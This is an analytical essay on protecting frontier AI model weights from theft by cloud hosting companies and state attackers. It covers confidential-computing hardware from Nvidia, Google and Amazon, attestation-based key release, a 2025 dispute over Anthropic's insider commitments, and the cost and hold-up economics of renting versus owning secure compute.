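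They also say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is a little too sweeping. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but include basic ones, and they aim to stop devices inserted into memory connections from leaking data. But in October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used such a device, built from less than $1,000 worth of parts. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to get around Nvidia's GPU protection. The attack needs physical access to the server, so two-person rules and guarded rooms would make it much harder, but a technician in an ordinary rented hall might manage it. This is a strong reason for the draft's request for an accelerator that does not rely on its host.

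The number of GPUs that can work together has been another limit. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists confidential mode for one GPU on Hopper servers, with a special mode for several, and for one or several GPUs on Blackwell servers. Every GPU in a server has to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. Eight Blackwell GPUs have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model but far too little to train one. The large Blackwell racks use Grace as their host processor, so they cannot use this method.

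Vera Rubin is a big step forward. Each rack has 72 GPUs with up to 288 gigabytes of memory each, or nearly 21 terabytes in total, and the protection covers the links between the GPUs. Nvidia says this protection hides models even from the cloud company, and that the attestation can work in a fully air-gapped network. Training a leading model takes many racks, and traffic between racks has to go over the ordinary data center network. According to TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, Nvidia also sells software that encrypts network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second.

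Vera Rubin does not fully meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia describes the processors and GPUs in a rack as one unified trust domain, so a breach of the processor's protection could still endanger the weights. Nvidia now designs that processor itself, so a lab no longer has to trust Intel or AMD, but this does not give the GPU the independence that Thiergart and colleagues want.

Google extended its Titanium security architecture to its AI chips, starting with the sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, to meet the needs of its own Private AI Compute service, which runs Google's models on users' personal data. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a component that gives each chip package a unique identity and supports attestation, and another that guards start-up. Google says the service's machines are hardened against physical theft of data. This goes further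 than Nvidia's stated aims, though "hardened" could mean many things. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the service for Google and noted that it relies on proprietary hardware. A rival lab that used the same protection would therefore have to take more of it on trust than Google does when protecting its own Gemini models.

On November 9, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a TPU for confidential work. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as a chip for running "frontier or proprietary models" next to a customer's most sensitive data. The 8t, a separate Google chip in the same generation, is for large-scale training. A lab worried about theft during training would need similar protection on the 8t.

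Amazon's Nitro system secures the host server by moving the software that manages it onto separate cards. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to the server or read customers' data in its memory. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. In April 2024 Amazon said it planned to let customers send encrypted data all the way to Trainium2, with secure communication between the chips. This would bring Trainium closer to what the draft calls for, but Nitro protects more against Amazon's own operators than against a spy with access to the hardware.

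Microsoft said in 2024 that the network of its Maia 100 chip supports encryption, and called this ideal for confidential computing. It has done more detailed public work on Nvidia's chips. With Intel and Nvidia, it wrote a draft attestation format for Intel hosts and Nvidia GPUs in its Azure cloud, which was published through the IETF, an internet standards body. On the public evidence, a lab that wanted confidential computing from Microsoft would do better to ask for Nvidia chips than for Microsoft's own.

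### Designing a chip or buying what everyone gets

A company that designs its own chips can add a security feature as soon as one of its products needs it. For example, Google's chip team added protection to TPUs because a Google service, Private AI Compute, needed it. The company's model developers can also influence the chip design early. Quartz (2026) reports that Google designed its eighth-generation training and inference chips in partnership with its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Google could also keep a security feature for its own machines, although it now sells TPUs to rivals.

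But Google is less self-sufficient than this suggests. *Google splits its next TPU in two*, from The Next Web, reports that Broadcom designed the training chip, the Taiwanese company MediaTek designed the inference chip, and TSMC, also Taiwanese, is to manufacture both. TSMC also makes Nvidia's leading chips, so an attacker who could tamper with chips at its factories would threaten Google as well as its rivals. *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the 8tx has an AMD host processor, while its sister chips have Arm processors. Google probably chose AMD because its processors have the memory encryption that Nvidia's method uses. If so, Google had to buy part of its security from a supplier that also sells to everyone else, even though it has the most complete set of its own hardware.

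Security features spread quickly when they are built into a chip sold on the open market. TechEDT lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including one hyperscaler, Microsoft, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. A lab that needs this protection can therefore choose among several providers, and a neocloud can offer it without designing its own chips. Companies can also share the designs of basic components. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly developed Caliptra, the identity component in Google's architecture, and released the design as open source.

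The drawback is that a chip sold to everyone is designed around what most customers want. Nertney and Mandakolathur introduce confidential computing by citing privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and America's health-data rules. A hospital wants to be sure that a cloud employee cannot read its patients' records, but it is unlikely to pay for a chip that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. Nvidia's recent progress fits this pattern, since extending confidential computing from one GPU to eight and then to 72, and encrypting the links between them, helps ordinary customers run larger models. Much stronger tamper protection and full independence from the host would mainly serve labs and governments.

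Designing its own chips seems to give a company little advantage on the common security features, which the whole market is getting, but may give it a large one on the last few that SL5 requires. The advantage also depends on whether the company uses it. Google could build an accelerator that meets the whole draft without having to persuade another company's customers to pay for it, but it has not announced one.

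### How the labs can influence chip design

OpenAI specified the security features it wanted in chips earlier than most. In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, it called for accelerators with their own cryptographic identity and attestation, and for model weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. It was starting work with Broadcom at about the same time, so it had the chance to build these features into its own chip.

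Their announcement in October 2025 covered enough accelerators to draw 10 gigawatts of power, with installation due to finish by the end of 2029. OpenAI said that designing the chip would let it build what it had learned from its models directly into the hardware. The other stated aim was to meet growing demand for AI. Security was not a stated aim, but a chip maker has little reason to publish its security features two years early, so the chip may still have them. The project is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI designs chips for security reasons.

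If OpenAI did include the features, it could control the key that signs the firmware, and no supplier can sell it that control. It would still rely on Broadcom for much of the engineering and on an outside factory. It would also have to find its own mistakes. Nvidia has worked on confidential GPUs for several generations, and outside researchers attack its products because so many people use them. A new chip with a single customer would get much less scrutiny.

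OpenAI and Nvidia also said, when they announced a partnership in September 2025, that they would coordinate their plans for future hardware and software. Nvidia and Anthropic made a similar agreement in November 2025, aimed at suiting future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's work. Their stated goals for running Anthropic's models were performance, efficiency and total cost, and they did not mention security.

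Anthropic has worked with Amazon's chip designers for longer. In November 2024 it said its engineers were helping Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, develop future generations of Trainium, and that they wanted to get as much computation as possible out of the hardware. This work puts Anthropic in a good position to ask for a key store or stronger memory protection, but the public record doesn't show whether it has asked.

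Buying TPUs gives Anthropic a different kind of control, because it can decide where the racks stand and who may touch them. It therefore no longer needs Google to run the host. In December 2025 Broadcom said it would sell Anthropic complete racks of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, under orders totaling $21 billion. But Google had finished designing Ironwood by then, so the purchase does not add any features to the chip. Google presumably also keeps control of the firmware, so Anthropic still has to trust its competitor for that.

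A customer of this size could have more influence over later generations. The Next Web calls Anthropic the anchor customer for the eighth-generation TPUs and puts its planned capacity for 2027 at 3.5 gigawatts. A lab making a purchase that large could insist on security features. But Anthropic's stated reasons for using Ironwood are commercial. In Google Cloud's announcement of the chip, Anthropic's head of compute mentioned growing demand, faster inference and training at larger scale.

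Anthropic could go further and design its own chip or buy a company that has one. Buying a company would save the time needed to hire a team, but any chip already sent to the factory would have only the security features its designers had chosen. A new design would probably arrive after the SL5 Task Force's schedule ends in 2028. It would make sense on security grounds only if Anthropic expected Nvidia, Amazon and Google all to refuse to provide the security features it needed.

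OpenAI and Anthropic might get more security features from chip makers by asking together. Security staff from both labs contributed to the SL5 draft, and Thiergart and colleagues say that chip providers took part in the group that steered the work. If both labs put the draft's requirements into their next orders, a chip maker could spread the design cost over two of the world's largest buyers. Neither lab has published a contract with such a clause, and there is little time left to add one for chips due to be running by 2028.

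## Keeping weights from the company that hosts them

A cloud company that keeps intruders out of its data centers can still read what its customers run there, unless something prevents it. The Canadian AI developer Cohere says in *Security Model*, a description of its encrypted service, that the company supplying the machines can read anything in their memory unless they use confidential computing to block this.

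A hosting company that builds competing models might take the weights for itself. A state could get the same access by recruiting one of the company's engineers or hacking the tools the engineer uses, which is probably the more important risk at SL4 and SL5. In both cases, the lab has to make it impossible for the people who run the machines to read the weights.

### How a lab releases the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company that works with AI labs, describes a design for keeping weights from the company that hosts them. The design assumes that an attacker, possibly the hosting company, controls everything outside a sealed part of the hardware, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage. The lab releases the key to the weights only after the sealed part has proved what it is and what software it is running.

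The lab starts by encrypting the weights and putting the encrypted file in the hosting company's storage. The company can see the file's size and which machines fetch it. It can delete the file, or keep a copy in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

Next, the company starts a sealed environment on one of its machines and loads into it a small program, called the loader, that will fetch the weights, decrypt them and run the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the lab and the company can both inspect it. The company can refuse to start the loader. Nothing at this step stops it from starting a doctored version that would leak the weights, but the doctored version does not have the key to decrypt them.

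The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. The hardware then signs an attestation that includes the public key and a fingerprint of the loader. The attestation travels to the lab's key service over the hosting company's network, so the company can block or delay it. If the company replaced the public key with its own, the signature would no longer match.

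The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the loader versions the lab has approved. A modified loader has a different fingerprint, so the service doesn't send it the key. If the loader is approved, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The hosting company carries this message too, and although it can block the message, it can't decrypt it.

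Finally, the loader decrypts the weights and the model starts answering requests. In the best version of the design, the sealed environment is in the accelerator and the host processor only passes on encrypted data. Other versions, including Nvidia's method for Hopper and Blackwell, also rely on a sealed environment on the host processor. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a service that the hosting company can run without being able to read the model or the customers' requests. The procedure can therefore stop the company from copying the weights, but the company can still see how busy the machine is. It can also cut the lab off. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, it can turn off the machine, block its network or refuse to launch the service.

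### Where the lab keeps the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The most convenient option is the hosting company's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations from that company's machines. But the company then has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them, and only its own software rules prevent it from doing so. This setup would also let an outside hacker who took over the lab's administrator account on Amazon's cloud find the encrypted weights, edit the access rules to give themselves permission, and decrypt the file.

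Alternatively, the lab can run the key service on its own machine or on a different company's cloud. A hosting company that wanted to cheat would then have to break into the lab or the second cloud company. But the lab has to build a secure key service, which is hard, and protect the connection between the service and the machines that use it. It also has to check attestations correctly, because a mistake could let a doctored loader pass.

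At SL4 and SL5, RAND also asks that the hardware generate the key inside the sealed environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean that the key service has to run inside the sealed environment too. Nobody at the lab could then hand over the key, even under pressure. But some sealed environments have no permanent storage, so the lab would have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

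For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a research model that a few machines load now and then. A lab that constantly starts new machines to serve customers would have to keep the service connected much of the time.

### What can still go wrong

A lab has to keep its list of approved loaders up to date. Suppose it finds a flaw in last year's loader and replaces it, but forgets to remove the old version from the list. The hosting company can start the old loader, which passes the check because it is genuine, and then use the flaw to access the weights.

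The lab also needs to know that the loader it inspected is the one running. If the hosting company compiles the source code, it could add something that leaks the weights. To check for this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a build process that always gives exactly the same result, so that each side can build the program separately and compare. Without such a process, a lab can examine the compiled program with analysis tools, but this takes more work and is less certain.

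The strength of an attestation also depends on who signs it. In Amazon's Nitro system, Amazon's own hardware signs the attestation for the machine, so it is convincing only to someone who trusts Amazon to protect the signing key and not misuse it. When an Nvidia GPU in an Amazon data center signs the attestation, the evidence about the GPU comes from Nvidia, and Amazon would need Nvidia's help or a flaw in the GPU to fake it.

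Nvidia's threat model leaves out physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that can reveal a secret). Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken this kind of protection. This gap is most useful to the hosting company, or to a state with an agent there, because the company owns the machines and employs the technicians who work on them.

The design also covers inference but not training. During training, the weights are in the memory of machines that the lab may also be renting. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the lab can either train inside a sealed environment, or harden the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted copies of the weights afterwards. The second option could leave the hosting company able to reach the weights for the months that training takes.

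In 2025 Anthropic was working on a version that still required it to trust the hosting company. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small loader that sits in its own virtual machine and runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. A key service releases the keys once it has verified the loader. But the hosting company's software isolates the loader from everything else on the machine. Anthropic said that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure that software and the physical data center.

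That design would hinder a hacker who had broken into the rest of Anthropic's inference software, but it would not stop a determined hosting company. Anthropic said the work was at too early a stage to predict its outcome. Chips have improved since then, and with better ones the lab would no longer have to trust the hosting company's software.

### Renting machines or selling through a cloud

The cases so far involve a lab running its own model on someone else's machines. Labs also let cloud companies sell their models, and sometimes the cloud company runs the model too. Customers can get Anthropic's Claude in several ways that look similar to them but give the hosting company very different roles.

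| How a customer gets Claude | Who operates the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's machines, with possible exceptions for older accounts |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's machines, in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's machines |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |

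Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud business. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon handles the customer's login and bill, and Anthropic runs everything else. This is close to ordinary renting, since Anthropic can choose the software, watch the logs and operate its own key service. But even on a bare-metal machine, the cloud company controls the building and the hardware.

Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from many developers, is different. AWS's *Data protection* says that the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each developer in each region where the service operates. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software into those accounts. The developer cannot access the accounts or Bedrock's logs. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run Claude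 there. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on Amazon to notice anyone stealing the weights from those machines.

Amazon restricts its own staff's access too. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the software that runs Bedrock's models. Amazon left out the usual remote login tools, and every software update needs a valid signature. The parts that handle weights must also produce attestations. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models run on Mantle, so these restrictions should also cover the OpenAI models that Amazon now sells.

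This protects well against a dishonest technician but less well against Amazon as a company, because Amazon runs the system that approves software. Amazon's main promise is that no operator can access customers' data, such as their prompts and the model's answers. It makes no equally explicit promise about a developer's weights, and it doesn't explain in its account of Mantle who holds the keys to them. If Amazon holds the keys, it could in principle decrypt the weights.

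Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* that in these deals the cloud company "ideally" has no access, or very limited access, to the weights. They are market analysts describing what the parties want, and they do not report how well any company has achieved it.

Selling through Bedrock also puts the weights in more places where a thief could try to steal them. Customers can call Claude from 27 AWS regions, but only seven offer to handle the request within the region. In the others, Amazon may send it elsewhere. So copies of the weights are probably in at least seven regions, and perhaps in many more.

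Microsoft has a smaller role with Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists both hosting options as services that Anthropic operates, and Microsoft says the same about the models that run on its machines. On Foundry, the strongest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, are available only under the "Hosted on Anthropic" option, whereas Amazon hosts and operates them on Bedrock. This may be because Anthropic trusts Microsoft less with its best models. But several older and weaker models are also missing from Microsoft's machines, so the reason could instead be the work of adapting each model or a shortage of suitable chips.

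When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, including the model weights, would run through 2032. Encrypting the weights to keep them from Microsoft would make little sense where Microsoft has a contractual right to use them, but OpenAI would still need to protect Microsoft's copies from spies inside Microsoft.

Labs have commercial reasons for accepting these arrangements. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a lab gets access to the cloud company's customers, and to computing power without an expensive multi-year contract. Some customers also want the cloud company to be in charge. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organizations that need certain US government approvals or want Amazon to be the only company processing their data. InfoQ (2026) quotes an online comment by someone working with a large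 Dutch bank, who said the bank does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how Anthropic processes the data. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a customer's interests can conflict with the lab's. A bank may want to keep the lab away from its data, and the easiest way to do that is to let the cloud company run the model, which leaves the lab with less control over its weights.

### The 2025 argument about cloud executives

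In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would start offering Claude. On the same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). Under the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at the time, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers.

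Habryka argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams, and that Anthropic was putting its weights in their ordinary data centers. If a senior executive approved the theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, because the cloud company controls the access records and decides which machine runs a new copy of Claude. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, which would mean Anthropic was breaking its promise.

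Habryka inferred where the weights were stored from where Claude was sold. This is reasonable for Bedrock, but Anthropic can sell Claude through Foundry without putting it on Microsoft's machines, as the "Hosted on Anthropic" option shows. Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic and Pattern Labs had just published a list of protections that most data centers lacked. Anthropic's statement that it relied on its providers for physical security supports this point, though neither document includes a test of whether a real provider could get the weights out.

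Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including clouds, without exception. Clinton said it would eventually do the same for higher levels, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton pointed to the policy's May 2025 update, which had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, and added some comments off the record.

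Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise said publicly that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve of it, at least until AI became far more capable. He was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups using the models of that time, and did not think this kind of theft would add much to that danger.

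This reply is consistent with Clinton's, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data center even if the standard didn't cover dishonest executives at the company that owned the building. But neither of them publicly claimed that a hosting company would be unable to take the weights. Karnofsky guessed that taking the weights would be quite difficult for people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorized to access them, and he was not confident even about that.

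Habryka also thought an attempt was unlikely. Habryka's personal guesses were a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Habryka compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which the company did despite how much it stood to lose if caught. The year is now over, but the 6% guess is hard to check because a successful thief would have tried to keep the theft secret.

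Much of the disagreement was about the word "insider". Anthropic's policy separated "basic" from "sophisticated" insider risk by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider was someone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. The policy did not clearly state whether that person had to work for Anthropic, so it was unclear whether the promise covered cloud companies' staff.

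| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | What this means for cloud staff |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic employees with access to the systems | They are outsiders, so Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies among them |
| Anyone with access to the systems | Many of them are insiders, so the promise does not cover them |
| Only people authorized to access the weights themselves | Most of them are outsiders, so the promise covers them again |

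Habryka preferred the first reading. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered and had a separate rule for partners' data centers, which suggests that its writers considered partners a separate group. Habryka asked five to 15 people, many with some background in security, and none of them shared Karnofsky's interpretation. This was an informal poll by someone with a stake in the answer, but it suggests that the policy misled ordinary readers. Habryka estimated that the broad second reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

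Karnofsky thought that people with authorized access were a natural group whoever employed them, and cited a US government page on insider threats. A commenter who searched RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* for "insider" reported that one phrase seemed to allow for non-employees, but that almost everywhere RAND discussed insiders it mentioned only employees. This favors Habryka's reading. Karnofsky later said he had meant the third reading, which counts few people at the cloud companies as insiders, and was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. Habryka thought this revived the original accusation, because most cloud executives and technicians would then count as outsiders.

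Karnofsky conceded that the wording needed attention and promised to argue for clarifying or revising it in the next version. Karnofsky also doubted that such a detailed policy had been a good idea, because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. Habryka thought it was "a fine call" not to defend against major US competitors, as long as Anthropic said so in the policy. Habryka suggested naming the big compute providers as an exception, choosing another word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining "insider".

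I think Habryka had the better reading of the text and Karnofsky the better estimate of the danger at the time.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but it still uses the disputed term. Its August 2026 risk report again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to Faisal. It is unclear whether that phrase covers an executive or technician at Amazon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) finds that AI's growing ability to hack was the biggest reason for changes to the risk report, including its appendix on weight security. Better hacking tools make outsiders more dangerous, but they could also help a cloud employee who already has some access.

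Anthropic could exclude cloud staff from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers by calling them insiders, but this would not help it reach RAND's levels. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers a lab should stop. If "insiders" covers cloud staff, a lab has to defend its weights against them to reach SL3. To reach SL4, it also has to defend the weights against a state that has recruited them.

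## Rent, lease or build, and how a supplier gains power

A lab that does not want to trust a cloud company's staff with its weights can keep the weights at a site it controls, but it then has to pay for its own guards, shielded rooms and staff vetting. Whether the lab can afford this depends mainly on how much computing it does, because it pays for much of the security once, whereas a cloud company charges a markup on every machine every year.

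### A cost rule for owning a site

Let C be what a lab's computing would cost each year before any cloud company's markup, including chips, power, buildings and ordinary staff. If the cloud company adds a markup m, renting costs C × (1 + m) a year. If the lab runs its own site and security raises the running costs by a share s, owning costs C × (1 + s) a year. The lab also has to spend a fixed amount F on things such as shielding, security design and a vetting program. Over T years, owning is cheaper when:

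F < (m − s) × C × T

The right-hand side is what the lab saves by not renting, so renting is cheaper if F is larger than that.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article about its IPO prospectus. Four such quarters would cost $22.4 billion. If we assume, for illustration, that the markup is 20%, security adds 5% to running costs and the site lasts five years, Anthropic would save 15% of $22.4 billion each year. That adds up to $16.8 billion over five years, and Anthropic could spend up to that much on F. On the same assumptions, a lab that spends $0.2 billion a year on computing could afford only $0.15 billion.

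The $16.8 billion is too high, because Anthropic's reported expense already includes whatever markup its suppliers charge. Taking out a 20% markup leaves a C of about $18.7 billion and lowers the limit to $14 billion. The result also changes a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Case | Most Anthropic could spend on F |
|---|---|
| Markup 20%, security cost 5%, five years | $14.0 billion |
| Markup of 10% | $5.1 billion |
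| Markup of 40% | $28.0 billion |
| Security adds 15% to running costs | $4.7 billion |
| The site is useful for only three years | $8.4 billion |
| Anthropic pays F now and discounts later savings by 10% a year | $10.6 billion |
| Only a tenth of the computing has to move to the secure site | $1.4 billion |

If security adds as much to the running costs as the cloud company's markup, owning never becomes cheaper than renting. The markup is therefore the most important number to get right, and it probably differs from lab to lab. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three such partnerships and found that some of the labs got discounts significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones. A lab with a large discount would save less by leaving its cloud company.

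The last row of the table is closest to what the SL5 draft would require, since customer service could stay on rented machines. The lab would then spread the fixed cost over far less computing.

Small labs are in a much worse position. A lab a hundredth of the size cannot get a vetting program or a secure key service for a hundredth of the cost, and the same is true of some running costs. For example, ten posts under the two-person rule need about 84 full-time employees, who cost $21 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's computing costs but more than 10% of the smaller lab's, so this expense alone is more than double the 5% in the example. State-grade security is therefore more likely to push a small lab toward a cloud company than it is to push OpenAI or Anthropic toward one.

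The rule assumes that a cloud company would provide the same security for its normal markup. It can do so at ordinary security levels, where thousands of customers share the cost of the guards and engineers. But an SL5 enclave would hold one lab's weights in rooms that other customers could not use, so the cloud company would have to recover most of the cost from that lab. It might still provide the enclave more cheaply by reusing designs and staff from its government work. The lab would also have to pay for its researchers' own Red Zones whether it rented or not, so the comparison should include only the part of F that renting would save.

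The rule also doesn't account for the time it takes to build. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists failing to get enough computing power as a significant risk to its business. A lab in that position may rent whatever machines are available, even at a high markup, because it could lose far more in sales and research by waiting two years for its own site.

### Leasing on a supplier's credit

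A lab can also lease a building and the machines in it, which avoids the cloud company's markup without requiring the lab to raise all the money upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic. Investors fund the machines and the buildings with loans that the rent repays. Some lend to a company that exists only to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Others lend to companies that build data centers, and Fluidstack leases these and supplies the space to Anthropic.

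Lenders worry that a young company might stop paying, so they want a more established company to share the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU racks, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans for them. Google backs Fluidstack's rent. The largest group of loans backed by Broadcom carries 5.75% interest, and the loans without its backing carry 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the backed lenders are also repaid first.

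A lab can therefore move out of a cloud company's data centers and still depend on its suppliers' credit. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease on the racks or arrange to sell them. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data center projects, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. A default could put one of these companies in charge of the machines or the building when the lab was short of money and staff, though it would not give either company the keys to encrypted weights. A careful lab would make sure it had the right to erase everything before a takeover.

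The $4.5 billion in loans without Broadcom's backing is evidence that investors will also lend on Anthropic's own promise to pay. If Anthropic keeps paying, it may need less help from its suppliers next time.

### Hold-up

A company can lose bargaining power by investing in a business relationship. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so the printer breaks even at the agreed price of $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its price to just over $3,500, and the printer is still better off accepting than switching customers. Economists call this hold-up, and in this example it gains the publisher nearly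 $2,000 a day at the printer's expense.

*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) describes the same change in terms of competition. Before a contract, a buyer can choose among many bidders. Afterwards, the buyer and the winner have both invested in working together, so the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. At renewal, there may in effect be only one buyer and one seller.

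A buyer can get into the same position as the printer, who was a seller. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on security for one cloud company's machines, and $300 million of that work would be useless anywhere else. Moving would mean spending the $300 million again. When the contract comes up for renewal, the cloud company can ask for almost $300 million more than a rival would and still keep the lab as a customer. This is called lock-in, and it is smaller when the lab can reuse more of the work elsewhere.

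Keys are fairly easy to move if the lab runs its own key service. The lab has to configure the service to accept attestations from the new machines, but it can keep the rest. A lab that has used the cloud company's key service needs a replacement before it can leave, and has to re-encrypt the weights under new keys.

Security work built for particular chips is harder to move between clouds. A loader written and tested for Nvidia's confidential computing could run, with some changes, at any of the many clouds that offer it. A loader that relies on Amazon's Nitro or on Google's protections for TPUs would need much more rewriting to run elsewhere, and the lab's security team would have to look for flaws in an unfamiliar system.

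Audits are the hardest to transfer, because an inspector approves a particular building and the way particular people run it. If the lab moves, the new site has to be audited from scratch, and some of the vetted technicians will stay with their employer. If SL5 comes to require government approval, getting the new site approved could take longer than moving the computers.

The financial cost of lock-in from security may be modest. If a supplier used it to extract an extra $300 million from a lab paying $5 billion a year on a five-year contract, the lab would lose about 1% of the contract's total price. Delay is the bigger danger. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggested to FTC staff that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so, and that was an ordinary migration without shielded rooms or vetted guards. A lab facing a two-year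 wait for another SL5 site might accept a much larger price increase or other terms it disliked.

The cloud company may have less to lose than the lab. In a document that FTC staff quote, one cloud company observed that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines it had built for that partner or use them itself. Security could make the relationship more equal, because shielded racks and a hall designed around one lab's enclave would be worth little to the next tenant. Whoever paid for them would then have less power to resist the other side's demands for better terms. A landlord that understood this would want a long lease or a large payment in advance.

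Cloud companies also own shares in the labs, which gives them a weak reason not to overcharge. A company that owned 10% of a lab would lose only about ten cents through its shares for every extra dollar it charged the lab. Reputation is probably a better safeguard, because other labs would hesitate to sign with a supplier known for exploiting its customers.

A contract can fix the price for years, but it can't cover every possible problem. When researchers published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025, a lab that relied on confidential computing had a new reason to want better physical protection for its servers. If its contract did not mention such protection, the lab had to negotiate with a supplier it could not easily leave. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves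 open. State-grade security probably involves more surprises than most purchases, because attackers look for weaknesses nobody planned for.

Grossman and Hart also showed that the fear of hold-up can do harm before anyone raises a price, because a company that expects to lose part of the benefit of an investment will invest less. A lab might therefore avoid security work that is useful at only one cloud, even if that work would protect its weights best. The lab would then end up with weaker security instead of greater dependence, and an outsider might not notice.

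Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's main historical example was General Motors, which they said bought the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926 after Fisher exploited a long-term contract. Ronald Coase later reviewed the evidence and argued that no hold-up had taken place. The mechanism is sound, but a lab's dependence on a supplier does not prove that the supplier will exploit that dependence.

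### Several suppliers mean several copies

The usual defense against hold-up is to have another supplier. According to Forlini, Anthropic has spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at different cloud companies. Anthropic says this makes it less dependent on any one supplier. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could shift some work to Google.

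A lab can move work that uses a model's weights only to hosts that have a copy of them, and each additional copy gives a thief another place to try. Suppose each host has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of losing the weights that year is 2% with one host and about 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5) with five. Over five years, the chance grows to about 9.6% with one host and about 40% with five.

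In practice, the five hosts share some risks. All of them may run the same Nvidia firmware and the lab's own loader, and one of the lab's engineers may have access to every site. If half of each host's 2% yearly risk came from a flaw common to all five, the combined yearly risk would be about 5.9%, compared with 9.6% if the risks were independent. If all of it did, five hosts would be no riskier than one, because any attack that worked at one would work at the rest.

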